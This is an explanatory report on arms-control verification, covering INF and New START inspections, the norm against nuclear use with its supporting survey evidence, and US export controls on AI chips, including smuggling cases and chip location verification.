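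American inspectors also lived beside a factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet inspectors lived beside one at Magna in Utah. According to The Moscow Times (2012), Votkinsk was chosen because it had made the SS-20 and was still making the SS-25, a slightly larger missile with a single warhead and intercontinental range. The treaty permitted the SS-25, so the Americans had to check that no banned missile was hidden inside a permitted one.

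The same problem arose at the bases, because the Soviet Union was moving SS-25s into former SS-20 sites. The missiles sat in sealed canisters, and opening every canister would have shown the Americans a modern missile they had no right to examine. The negotiators settled on measuring the neutrons that nuclear warheads give off, which pass through the canister wall and produce a different pattern for the SS-20's three warheads than for the SS-25's one.

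In the summer of 1989 an American team measured both types of missile at Soviet bases, and its Soviet escorts confirmed the readings on the spot. These readings became the benchmark for later visits, when inspectors placed their detector outside a canister while the escorts watched and kept their own record. If a reading differed from the benchmark by more than 50 percent, the hosts had to open the canister. The inspectors could also pick one canister at random for opening, whatever the readings were.

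Inspectors could tell the two missiles apart even with a margin of 50 percent, because three similar warheads would give off roughly three times as many neutrons as one. Such a rough measurement, taken from outside, also revealed little about how the warhead worked. A detailed gamma-ray spectrum would have revealed much more about its materials. The conference paper *Radiation detection in treaty verification* notes that the neutron measurement was the INF Treaty's only check on the nuclear parts of the weapons.

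### Counting warheads under New START

Inspectors used the detector for a different purpose under the later START and New START treaties, according to Sandia Lab News, a publication of the American laboratory that designed it. They pointed it at objects that the host had declared non-nuclear, to confirm the declaration.

New START took effect in February 2011, and both sides met its limits within the seven years it allowed. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, its ceiling of 1,550 warheads was about 30 percent below SORT's limit of 2,200 and 74 percent below START's 6,000. These comparisons are rough because the treaties used different counting rules. New START counted each bomber as one warhead, however many bombs it could carry.

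Twice a year the two governments exchanged lists of their missiles, launchers and bombers, with a serial number for each, and they notified each other when they moved or converted one. Inspectors checked the lists. At a missile base, the hosts declared how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors chose one missile to examine. The hosts opened it with covers over the warheads, so that the inspectors could count them without seeing their shape. Since the hosts did not know in advance which missile would be chosen, a false declaration about any of them was risky. The two sides had carried out 328 inspections by March 2020, when the pandemic interrupted them.

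### The Krasnoyarsk radar and the 9M729 missile

National intelligence, not treaty inspectors, exposed the two best-known violations. One was a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, which an American satellite photographed in 1983. The missile-defence treaty of 1972 allowed new early-warning radars only along a country's borders, facing outward, because an inland radar could help guide a nationwide defence. The Krasnoyarsk radar stood hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and pointed across Siberia. The Soviet government said it was for tracking spacecraft, then admitted the violation in 1989 and dismantled it. The treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew to build its own missile defences.

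The dispute over the 9M729, a Russian cruise missile, ended in the collapse of the INF Treaty. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a ground-launched missile with a banned range, and it later identified the missile as the 9M729. American officials explained in 2018 that Russia had used two kinds of test, each apparently legal. Russia flew the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty permitted for weapons meant for ships or aircraft, and fired it over shorter distances from a truck. Together, they said, the tests allowed Russia to develop a mobile missile with a banned range. Russia replied that the missile could not fly 500 kilometres. The right to inspect under the treaty had expired in 2001, so inspectors could not check. The United States left the treaty in 2019.

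The United States detected both violations but obtained a remedy only at Krasnoyarsk, where the Soviet leadership had come to value better relations with Washington more than the radar. Sceptics see such violations as part of a pattern, and *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (Trachtenberg, 2025) argues that meaningful arms control with Russia and China is impossible because both want to overturn the existing order. These two cases support only the weaker conclusion that detecting a violation does not guarantee a remedy.

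### The end of New START

Inspections never resumed after the pandemic, because Russia refused to readmit inspectors in 2022, during its war in Ukraine. On 21 February 2023, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty but promised to respect the limits. It stopped sending data, and the United States then stopped sending its own.

For a while, satellites and other intelligence filled the gap well enough. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, the American compliance report for 2024 concluded that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of the year. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* notes that the report also expressed "high confidence" that there had been no large-scale breach. This fits Coe and Vaynman's model, since a few extra warheads hardly matter when each side has about 1,550.

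In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired, without verification. President Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but rejected the offer on 5 February 2026, the day the treaty expired. He called New START a bad deal, said Russia was violating it, and wanted experts to negotiate a better one. NIPP (2026), an American defence institute, also quotes Secretary of State Marco Rubio as saying that Russia had stopped implementing the treaty in 2023.

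China was another reason. *Садитесь, тройка!*, an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reports that Washington did not want to limit its arsenal while China was expanding its own, and would accept new limits only if China joined. The Pentagon expects China to have 1,000 warheads by 2030, according to NTI, a nuclear security organisation. That would still be far fewer than the United States or Russia has, and China has traditionally refused to negotiate until they make deep cuts.

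Kommersant describes the result as the first time since the 1970s that Moscow and Washington have had no arms control treaty, no tacit understanding and no talks on a new agreement. Some Cold War agreements on hotlines and notifications remain in force, but they do not limit weapons. It is unclear whether a tacit understanding exists. Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov said in February that Russia would hold its forces steady if the United States did, and the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* left open whether the two countries had reached an informal arrangement. Both countries could add warheads to existing missiles, and TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable* reports that the US Air Force says it is ready to do so if ordered.

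On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, China. They declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that the statement set out no steps towards limiting arsenals, but that Xi did not repeat the usual demand for American and Russian cuts. A week later Putin's aide Yuri Ushakov said that no separate three-way consultations were planned, according to Bashinform's *Ушаков* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) notes that the five NPT nuclear powers have held a similar dialogue since 2010 without tangible results.

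As a modest next step, the United States, Russia and China could all promise to stay below New START's old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* argues that China could accept this, because it would probably stay below 700 even if it filled every launcher it has. But Washington wants to slow China's build-up, and a limit that does not bind China would do little to achieve that.

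### From 70,300 warheads to 12,187

The number of nuclear warheads in the world fell by 83 percent, from about 70,300 in 1986 to about 12,187 at the start of 2026, according to *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025, since updated). The United States and Russia still own about 86 percent of the remaining warheads.

The treaties can directly account for only part of the fall in warheads. By START's counting rules, each side had a little over 10,000 deployed strategic warheads in 1990. Cutting this to 1,550 each removed roughly 17,500 from deployment, equal to about 30 percent of the worldwide fall of 58,000. The missiles destroyed under the INF Treaty had carried a few thousand more. Even these figures overstate the treaties' direct effect, because none of the treaties required either country to destroy warheads, which could be removed from missiles and stored.

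Much of the rest consisted of short-range weapons and reserves that no treaty covered. In the autumn of 1991, Presidents Bush and Gorbachev each announced that they would withdraw thousands of short-range weapons, without a treaty or inspectors. The Cold War was ending, and both militaries had far more warheads than they could use. *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019) says that in the 1990s many former champions of binding treaties came to believe that voluntary steps and joint projects to secure weapons would reduce the danger faster.

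Kristensen and colleagues also reject the habit of crediting recent agreements for the reduction, since the vast majority of it took place in the 1990s. Earlier treaties could have contributed, because the INF Treaty dates from 1987 and START from 1991. Years of inspections probably made it easier for each government to believe that the other was disarming, and so to make cuts that no treaty required. Better relations seem to have been the main cause of both the treaties and the cuts. The treaties' more distinctive contribution was to make the reductions visible and discourage a quick reversal.

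That protection is now gone, and so are the official figures that the two governments declared under New START. Outside analysts used to rely on those figures, but *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates deployments without them. It puts the number of warheads available for military use at 9,745 in January 2026, about 130 more than a year earlier. The total including retired warheads is still falling, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling the retired ones, and they seem to dismantle fewer each year.

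## The norm against using nuclear weapons

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Nagasaki on 9 August 1945, although several nuclear-armed countries have lost or nearly lost wars since then. The nuclear powers have never agreed to ban the use of these weapons. In 1996 the International Court of Justice found that using them was generally unlawful, but could not decide whether it would be unlawful for a state whose survival was at stake. Many scholars believe a shared sense that using nuclear weapons is wrong has held governments back. Scientists were the first to attempt this kind of cultural restraint, before anyone had built a bomb.

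### Szilard's attempt to keep fission secret

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began looking for a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, five years before the discovery of fission. He patented his ideas and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other (Weart, 1976, *Scientists with a secret*). His colleagues thought his chain reaction would not work, and they disliked secrecy in science.

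News of fission reached New York in January 1939. A chain reaction would be possible if each splitting uranium nucleus released enough neutrons to split others, and Szilard wanted to keep Germany from learning whether it did. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, replied "Nuts!" In March their experiments showed that fission released about two neutrons, and Fermi reluctantly agreed to delay publication. Szilard and his friends also won over Niels Bohr of Denmark, leading physicists in Britain and a research group in Washington. Under their plan, authors would still send papers to journals to establish who made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them.

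Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused to join a pact to withhold results. Joliot believed in open science and doubted that every laboratory would keep to a pact promoted, as far as he knew, by two refugees. He also needed publications to attract money for nuclear power. A news release had wrongly suggested that Americans had already published his group's main result. On 22 April the group published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, which began to support research.

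Szilard had more success in 1940. He held back his own paper on reactors, and a senior colleague persuaded Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that carbon absorbs so few neutrons that it would suit a reactor. In June the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded American journals to send fission papers to a committee of scientists, which decided what to withhold. The government had told the physicists to arrange any censorship themselves.

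German scientists later mismeasured carbon's absorption and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks Fermi's result might conceivably have changed the course of the war, but the German project had other problems too. The silence also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, who noticed in 1942 that American fission papers had stopped appearing and warned Stalin that the United States was probably working on a bomb. Hatz cites a study by Katja Grace that judged Szilard's success limited or ambiguous at best. In peacetime a single unwilling laboratory had been enough to defeat the plan, but by June 1940 the German army was overrunning France, and physicists who had opposed secrecy accepted it.

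### From the Franck Report to Pugwash

When the bomb was nearly ready, some of its makers tried to influence how the government used it. In June 1945 seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, including Szilard and their chairman, James Franck, signed the Franck Report. They predicted that other countries would soon catch up, and that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for international control. They proposed first demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island. Four senior physicists, including Oppenheimer and Fermi, advised the government that no demonstration was likely to end the war.

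Szilard then organised a petition to President Truman, but the scientists who had built the weapon had no say over its use. According to the Nuclear Museum, Oppenheimer talked the physicist Edward Teller out of supporting the petition, and General Groves did everything he could to keep it from reaching the president.

They gained more influence after the war, partly by meeting their Soviet counterparts. In July 1957, 22 scientists and scholars from both sides of the Cold War met in the Canadian village of Pugwash, two years after Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein had called for such a meeting. Participants in the Pugwash conferences spoke for themselves, so they could explore an idea without committing their governments. Many also advised those governments. In 1962 American and Soviet participants suggested monitoring a test ban with sealed, automatic seismic stations. Khrushchev took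 up the idea, but it did not settle the dispute over on-site inspections.

The political scientist Emanuel Adler gave the best-known account of this influence in a 1992 article, *The Emergence of Cooperation*. He described American arms control experts as an *epistemic community*, a network of specialists who share beliefs about how something works and what governments should do about it. In the late 1950s, strategists and scientists at institutions such as RAND, Harvard and MIT developed the idea that two enemies could both be safer if neither could gain by striking first. Some of them joined or advised the Kennedy administration, and the idea reached Soviet experts through publications, the Pugwash conferences and official talks.

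The idea implied that defending cities against missiles could be dangerous. A country with strong missile defences might be tempted to attack, and its rival would build more missiles to get through them. Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin rejected this argument when American leaders put it to him in 1967, because he saw defence as plainly moral. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting missile defences.

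Adler's account explains where the idea came from better than it explains why the Soviet Union accepted it. Soviet leaders may have accepted it simply because they feared losing an expensive race against superior American technology. Politicians can also choose experts who already agree with them. The experts Adler describes failed to stop the deployment of missiles with several warheads. Maas, who compared nuclear weapons with military AI in 2019, nevertheless concluded that organised groups of experts can effectively spur arms control.

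### The campaign against fallout

Radioactive fallout from nuclear tests was reaching people's food, which gave the public a more direct reason to object to the tests. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and one of them died. More than 30 million people in Japan signed petitions against the bomb. Researchers in St. Louis collected children's baby teeth and found rising amounts of strontium-90, a radioactive substance that the body stores like calcium. In 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations an appeal against testing that more than 9,000 scientists had signed.

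The protests made atmospheric tests politically damaging, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union paused all testing from late 1958 until the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961. Campaigners also helped bring about the 1963 treaty. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor who co-founded a leading American anti-testing group, carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev and helped organise public support for ratification. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. The Cuban missile crisis had also made both leaders keener on an agreement, so the movement was probably one necessary cause among several.

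The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty stopped the tests that frightened people most. Protest then faded, and the United States conducted more nuclear tests after 1963 than before.

### Tannenwald's evidence for a taboo

The political scientist Nina Tannenwald made the main scholarly case that moral feeling also restrained the use of nuclear weapons in war. *The Nuclear Taboo* (Tannenwald, 1999) defines a norm as a shared expectation about right and wrong behaviour, and a taboo as an especially forceful prohibition. She argues that no explanation of the restraint is complete without the taboo, though she does not claim that it explains most of the restraint. She tests this by examining what American officials said to each other when they considered using the bomb.

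During the Korean War, President Truman's military advisers objected to atomic attacks on practical grounds, because they had few bombs to spare and saw few good targets. Officials also worried about the reaction abroad, especially if the United States used atomic weapons against Asians again. When Truman carelessly suggested in November 1950 that he was considering the bomb, British prime minister Clement Attlee hurried to Washington.

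President Eisenhower, who took office in 1953, had more than a thousand bombs and considered them a cheap way to end the Korean War. At a meeting that March, he agreed with his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that they had to destroy the "tabu" on atomic weapons. Dulles admitted that they could not use the bomb given world opinion at the time. This is strong evidence that the norm constrained them, because neither man shared the moral objection or was speaking to the public. Yet in May their government approved a plan to use atomic weapons against China if peace talks failed. The talks succeeded, so it was partly luck that the weapons were not used.

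In Vietnam the United States had plenty of nuclear warheads and was fighting an enemy without any. Defence secretary Robert McNamara later said he had privately advised Presidents Kennedy and Johnson never to use nuclear weapons first. In 1965 Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist at RAND, described several new nuclear weapons to State Department planners, including one that would explode in the United States and produce only conventional effects in Vietnam. The planners rejected them all. In 1968 the US commander in Vietnam set up a secret group to study nuclear options for defending a besieged base, but Washington quickly shut the group down.

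President Nixon had fewer scruples about using nuclear weapons. In 1969 his staff planned a massive attack on North Vietnam that might have included nuclear strikes on supply routes, but he cancelled it after huge anti-war protests. Tannenwald concludes that the taboo restrained Nixon because other people believed in it.

By the Gulf War of 1991, American officials were defending the taboo themselves. The month before the war began, President George H. W. Bush had decided not to retaliate with nuclear weapons even if Iraq used chemical weapons. Asked about small nuclear weapons, his chief of staff, John Sununu, reportedly said, "we just don't do things like that". The government still hinted at nuclear retaliation to frighten Iraq. Tannenwald also notes that the stigma on nuclear weapons made other kinds of destruction look more acceptable, such as the bombing of Iraq's power and water systems,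 which indirectly killed many civilians.

### Could fear and military judgement explain it?

Fear of retaliation easily explains why the United States and the Soviet Union did not attack each other with nuclear weapons once both could strike back. It explains less well why nuclear powers did not use them in wars against countries that had none, such as Britain's war with Argentina in 1982 and the Soviet war in Afghanistan. Nuclear weapons also did not deter Argentina or Iraq from fighting nuclear powers, perhaps because the leaders of both countries did not expect their opponents to use them.

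Sceptics answer that nuclear weapons would have been of little use in these wars. In 1967 four scientists, including the physicists Freeman Dyson and Steven Weinberg, told the Pentagon in a secret report that using nuclear weapons in Vietnam would bring little military advantage, and that American bases would be vulnerable if the enemy ever obtained such weapons. Colin Powell, the top American general in 1991, recalled a study showing that it would take a considerable number of small nuclear weapons to seriously damage a single Iraqi armoured division in the desert. In both wars leaders also worried about the long-term consequences of ending the tradition of non-use.

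Tannenwald replies that moral reluctance influenced the military judgements. Truman's dislike of the bomb had slowed planning for using it on the battlefield, which left the army unready in Korea. Officers who wanted to use it there tended to find suitable targets, while those who opposed it did not. This argument is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test, since almost any practical objection could then stem from the taboo.

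T. V. Paul, another political scientist, calls non-use a *tradition*, which leaders follow partly because breaking it would damage their reputation and set a dangerous precedent. The records fit this weaker idea at least as well. They clearly show that presidents expected outrage. The evidence that presidents found nuclear use unthinkable is less clear. McNamara and some of his colleagues apparently did, but Eisenhower and Nixon both considered it.

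### What Americans say they would support

Tannenwald thinks public opinion is one of the ways the taboo restrains leaders. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) tested this with a survey experiment on a national sample of Americans. Participants read an invented news story about a secret al-Qaeda nuclear weapons site in Syria, which the United States could destroy with conventional or nuclear missiles. Both options would kill about the same number of civilians, but the researchers varied each option's chance of success. When each had a 90 percent chance, 19 percent of participants preferred the nuclear strike. When the chance for conventional missiles fell to 45 percent, 51 percent preferred the nuclear strike, and 77 percent said they would approve of it if the president had already ordered it. Those who objected mainly feared that other countries would follow the example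 and use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies.

In a July 2015 survey, Sagan and Valentino recreated the choice Truman had faced in 1945. In their scenario, described in Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017), Iran attacks an American warship and Congress declares war. The president can either send troops to Tehran, where 20,000 Americans would die, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city. When the bomb would kill 100,000 civilians, 56 percent of respondents preferred to use it. When it would kill two million, 48 percent preferred it, and 60 percent said they would approve if the president used it. That well-known 60 percent includes people who would rather have sent troops but would have accepted the president's decision.

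In another version of the survey, the United States could end the war through diplomacy if it let Iran's supreme leader remain as a spiritual figurehead. More than 40 percent of respondents still favoured killing 100,000 Iranians, according to War on the Rocks' *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War*. Most supporters of the nuclear strike blamed the Iranian people for not overthrowing their government.

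Truthout's *Survey Reveals Public Support for Nuclear Strikes* reports that the researchers divided 620 people among different versions of the story. If 150 people read one version, a result of 60 percent would have a margin of error of about 8 points. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but a real taboo should have produced far lower ones.

Other researchers have found similar attitudes abroad. *Kettles of Hawks* (Dill, Sagan and Valentino, 2022) compares four countries and finds Israelis the most willing to use nuclear weapons, the French and Americans about equally willing, and the British the least. In all four, a majority or near majority accepted nuclear strikes that worked better than conventional ones, but support fell as expected civilian deaths rose. *When Foreign Countries Push the Button* (Schwartz, 2024) reports three experiments in the United States and one in India.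 People were about as willing to approve a nuclear strike by an ally or partner as one by their own government. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) uses the Iran story again and also finds substantial support.

Critics doubt that these answers predict what people would do in a real crisis. Gelpi and Assaf (2020), in *The Trump Taboo Test*, object that the stories are fictitious and leave out political stakes. Respondents also hear little of the debate that would surround a real decision. Schwartz cites studies in which support for using nuclear weapons fell after people read about ethical norms or the suffering of victims. Schwartz also cites studies in which Russians and South Koreans were more reluctant to use them, but fear may explain part of that reluctance, because the enemy in those cases could retaliate in kind.

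The best evidence for a norm comes from an American experiment by Sukin and co-authors that separately varied the type of weapon, the civilian deaths and the chance of success. Expected deaths mattered most, but people still strongly preferred some types of weapon to others when everything else was equal. This suggests that many people treat some weapons as worse in themselves, though they will set that feeling aside if enough is at stake.

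Sagan and Valentino have since tested whether arguments against nuclear use still persuade people who also hear counterarguments. CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion* reports that counterarguments largely eliminated the effect of most messages. The exception was the warning that American use might encourage others to attack the United States or its allies. This result fits Paul's idea of a tradition better than a moral taboo. But a self-interested norm may still be strong, and the surveys cannot show what presidents and their advisers feel. They do suggest that a president who wanted to use the bomb could find considerable public support.

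### The norm since the invasion of Ukraine

The norm has probably made nuclear use less likely, and public revulsion helped end most tests in the open air. But neither stopped governments from building weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union accumulated tens of thousands of warheads while their leaders grew more reluctant to use them. Arsenals could make the norm easier to keep if they deter the wars in which a leader might break it. But deterrence also requires governments to prepare to use nuclear weapons and to convince their enemies that they might.

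Russia has made nuclear threats since it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. President Putin put his nuclear forces on higher alert within days, and in November 2024 he approved a doctrine that widened the circumstances in which Russia might use nuclear weapons. But Russia did not use them in the autumn of 2022, when its army was losing ground, even though Ukraine had no nuclear weapons and no nuclear ally bound to defend it.

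The norm may have contributed to this restraint. Xi Jinping publicly opposed nuclear threats that November, and the G20 group of large economies, which includes Russia, called them inadmissible. But the United States had also warned Russia of catastrophic consequences, and a nuclear strike might not have won the war, so the episode is as hard to interpret as Vietnam. Even without a strike, Putin's threats may have succeeded in making Western governments more cautious about which weapons they sent.

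Restraint on testing looks less secure. From 1999 to 2025 only North Korea openly tested a nuclear weapon, although a treaty banning all nuclear tests has never taken effect. In October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered the United States to resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary said a few days later that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

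## Export controls on AI chips

On 7 October 2022 the United States began requiring a licence to export the most advanced AI chips to China, and normally refused to grant one. The rule also covered machines for making such chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs American export controls, has rewritten the rules several times since. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm alert, identifies one aim of the changes as limiting the compute that Chinese companies can use to develop and run frontier models, the most capable AI models. The policy resembles the nuclear suppliers' controls, except that the United States writes most of the rules.

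### Who makes the chips

A few American companies, chiefly Nvidia, design the best AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of them. TSMC prints the finest circuits using extreme ultraviolet light machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which feeds it data quickly, and three companies in South Korea and the United States make almost all of this memory. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how countries could verify AI agreements, concludes that nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today because it would be too large and complex to hide.

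A large training run takes tens of thousands of chips, so smuggling a suitcase of them achieves little. But AI chips are ordinary commercial goods, and companies ship them around the world by the million.

The United States controls only part of this supply chain. It has relied on the Dutch government to keep ASML's most advanced machines out of China, and it applies its own law to many chips made abroad with American technology. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes using the same chokepoint to halt dangerous training runs everywhere, but so far governments have used it mainly against particular countries.

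### Chips designed to fit the limits

BIS measures a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations the chip can perform each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

The 2022 rule restricted a chip if its total processing performance (TPP) was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with the H800, which calculated as fast as the H100 but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed the condition on data exchange. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP far below the limit.

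| Nvidia chip | Approximate TPP | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | Restricted since October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,800 | Allowed at first, restricted in October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,400 | Allowed at first; needed a licence from April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,800 | Licences possible since January 2026 |
| B200 | 36,000 | Restricted |

The H20 was more useful than its score suggests because it had faster memory than the H100, and memory speed often determines how quickly a chip can run a finished model. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, reports that China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the United States restricted them. Together they had the processing power of about 220,000 H100s.

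### From a worldwide rule to licensed sales

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide tiered licensing system for chips and controlled some model weights. Chip companies and several allied governments protested. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but BIS did not formally withdraw most of it until November 2026.

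Policy on sales to China changed repeatedly in 2025. The administration restricted sales of the H20 in April and reversed the restriction in July. In August it announced a deal to take 15 percent of Nvidia's and AMD's revenue from sales of certain chips there (AP, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans*, 2025). In December it agreed to let Nvidia sell the much faster H200 to China.

The rule for such sales, published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January, allows BIS to consider licence applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Exporters may ship China at most half as many of a given chip as they ship to American customers. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

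*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that BIS had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026. If most were comparable to the H200, they had more processing power in total than the chips Epoch AI estimates smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. But none of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia has since stopped H200 sales to China.

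The H200 is an older design, but 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented AI clusters in December 2025 mainly used chips from the same generation, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. A country that bought hundreds of thousands of H200s could train very capable models.

### Renting chips in other countries

Until late 2026, a Chinese company could often use chips it was not allowed to buy by renting time on them in a foreign data centre. BIS had earlier advised that the export rules did not cover providing computing power, because this was a service and no chip or software went to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed legislation to get that authority.

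BIS restricted the practice anyway in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Anyone exporting advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. That is about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The requirement also covers chips already abroad if the data centre's owner starts using them this way. Data centres that were already serving such customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

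The threshold applies to a single data centre or a linked group of them. A Chinese developer could therefore rent computing power below the threshold from each of several unconnected providers. This would help it serve users but would be an awkward way to train one large model.

The same rule requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American-owned and the exporter reports the sale. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries unusually high.

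### How many chips smugglers have moved

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought chips with the processing power of about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The 660,000 figure would be roughly a third of the country's AI compute.

The researchers reached this figure in two ways. First, they added up the chips that indictments and news reports described as diverted or missing (nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents), discounted doubtful allegations, and scaled up the total to account for undiscovered cases. Second, they estimated sales by dealers in China, where reselling the chips is legal. The methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000, which are close enough to be reassuring, but both depend on guesses. The researchers assumed that investigators notice about a quarter of diverted chips, partly because tax authorities detect a similar share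 of evasion. If the true share were 10 percent, the first estimate would be two and a half times as large.

Trade statistics provide separate evidence. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

Most of the known schemes used a buyer in a country where the sale was legal, much as Khan's suppliers used trading companies in Dubai. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro, a Californian server maker, over the sale of $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that allegedly sent many of them on to China. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how the group allegedly fooled inspectors by filling a site with non-working replicas that carried the right labels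 and serial numbers, and by having one member pose as an assistant from a local law firm.

Other prosecutions involved the same trade routes. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for tracking chips, cites the August 2025 charges against two Chinese nationals in California, who allegedly shipped Nvidia chips through freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia for almost three years. In October 2026 the authorities arrested the owner of another Californian server business over shipments worth more than $300 million. Investigators in these cases had to reconstruct the routes from shipping and payment records months or years after the shipments.

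American law makes it hard to hold the original seller responsible. Nvidia and the server makers are not liable for a reseller's diversion of chips unless they know about it, though they are not allowed to deliberately avoid finding out. BIS is also a small agency. Avellar and Grunewald judge that even the $450 million budget the administration has requested for 2027 would not fully close the gap in its resources.

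### Huang's testimony and the Megaspeed case

On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled. He blamed a supply chain too complicated to follow and said the diversion was happening among "our customers' customers' customer". He denied that Nvidia had broken export law or knowingly diverted anything, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

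Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a Singaporean data-centre company and major Nvidia customer that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia's staff could account for only about 86,000 of them at its sites. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, after the company blocked some inspections. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and the Justice Department is still investigating. Senators also asked about Huang's affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. Huang denied sharing confidential information with her, and the Chinese government calls the spying allegations baseless.

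BIS added Megaspeed to its Entity List, which restricts exports to named companies, on 23 November 2026, seventeen months after Nvidia stopped selling to the company. The New York Times had reported that Commerce agents investigated Megaspeed for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then went to the Justice Department. Commerce says it followed proper procedure.

### What a fast reply proves

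BIS could learn of diversions sooner if chips reported where they were. Satellite positioning is a poor way to do this, because the signals often do not reach inside data centres and can be faked. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, puts the cost of faking them as low as $200 and proposes timing how long a chip takes to answer a message instead. A trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip an unpredictable number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back.

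No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond, and the message has to go both ways. If the reply arrives after *t* milliseconds, then

distance from the landmark ≤ 300 km × *t* / 2.

A reply received in 10 milliseconds therefore cannot have come from more than 1,500 kilometres away. If the landmark is in Singapore, this rules out mainland China, all of which is farther away. To rule out China, a landmark in Bangkok would need a reply in less than about 5 milliseconds, the time light takes to travel the about 800 kilometres to the Chinese border and back.

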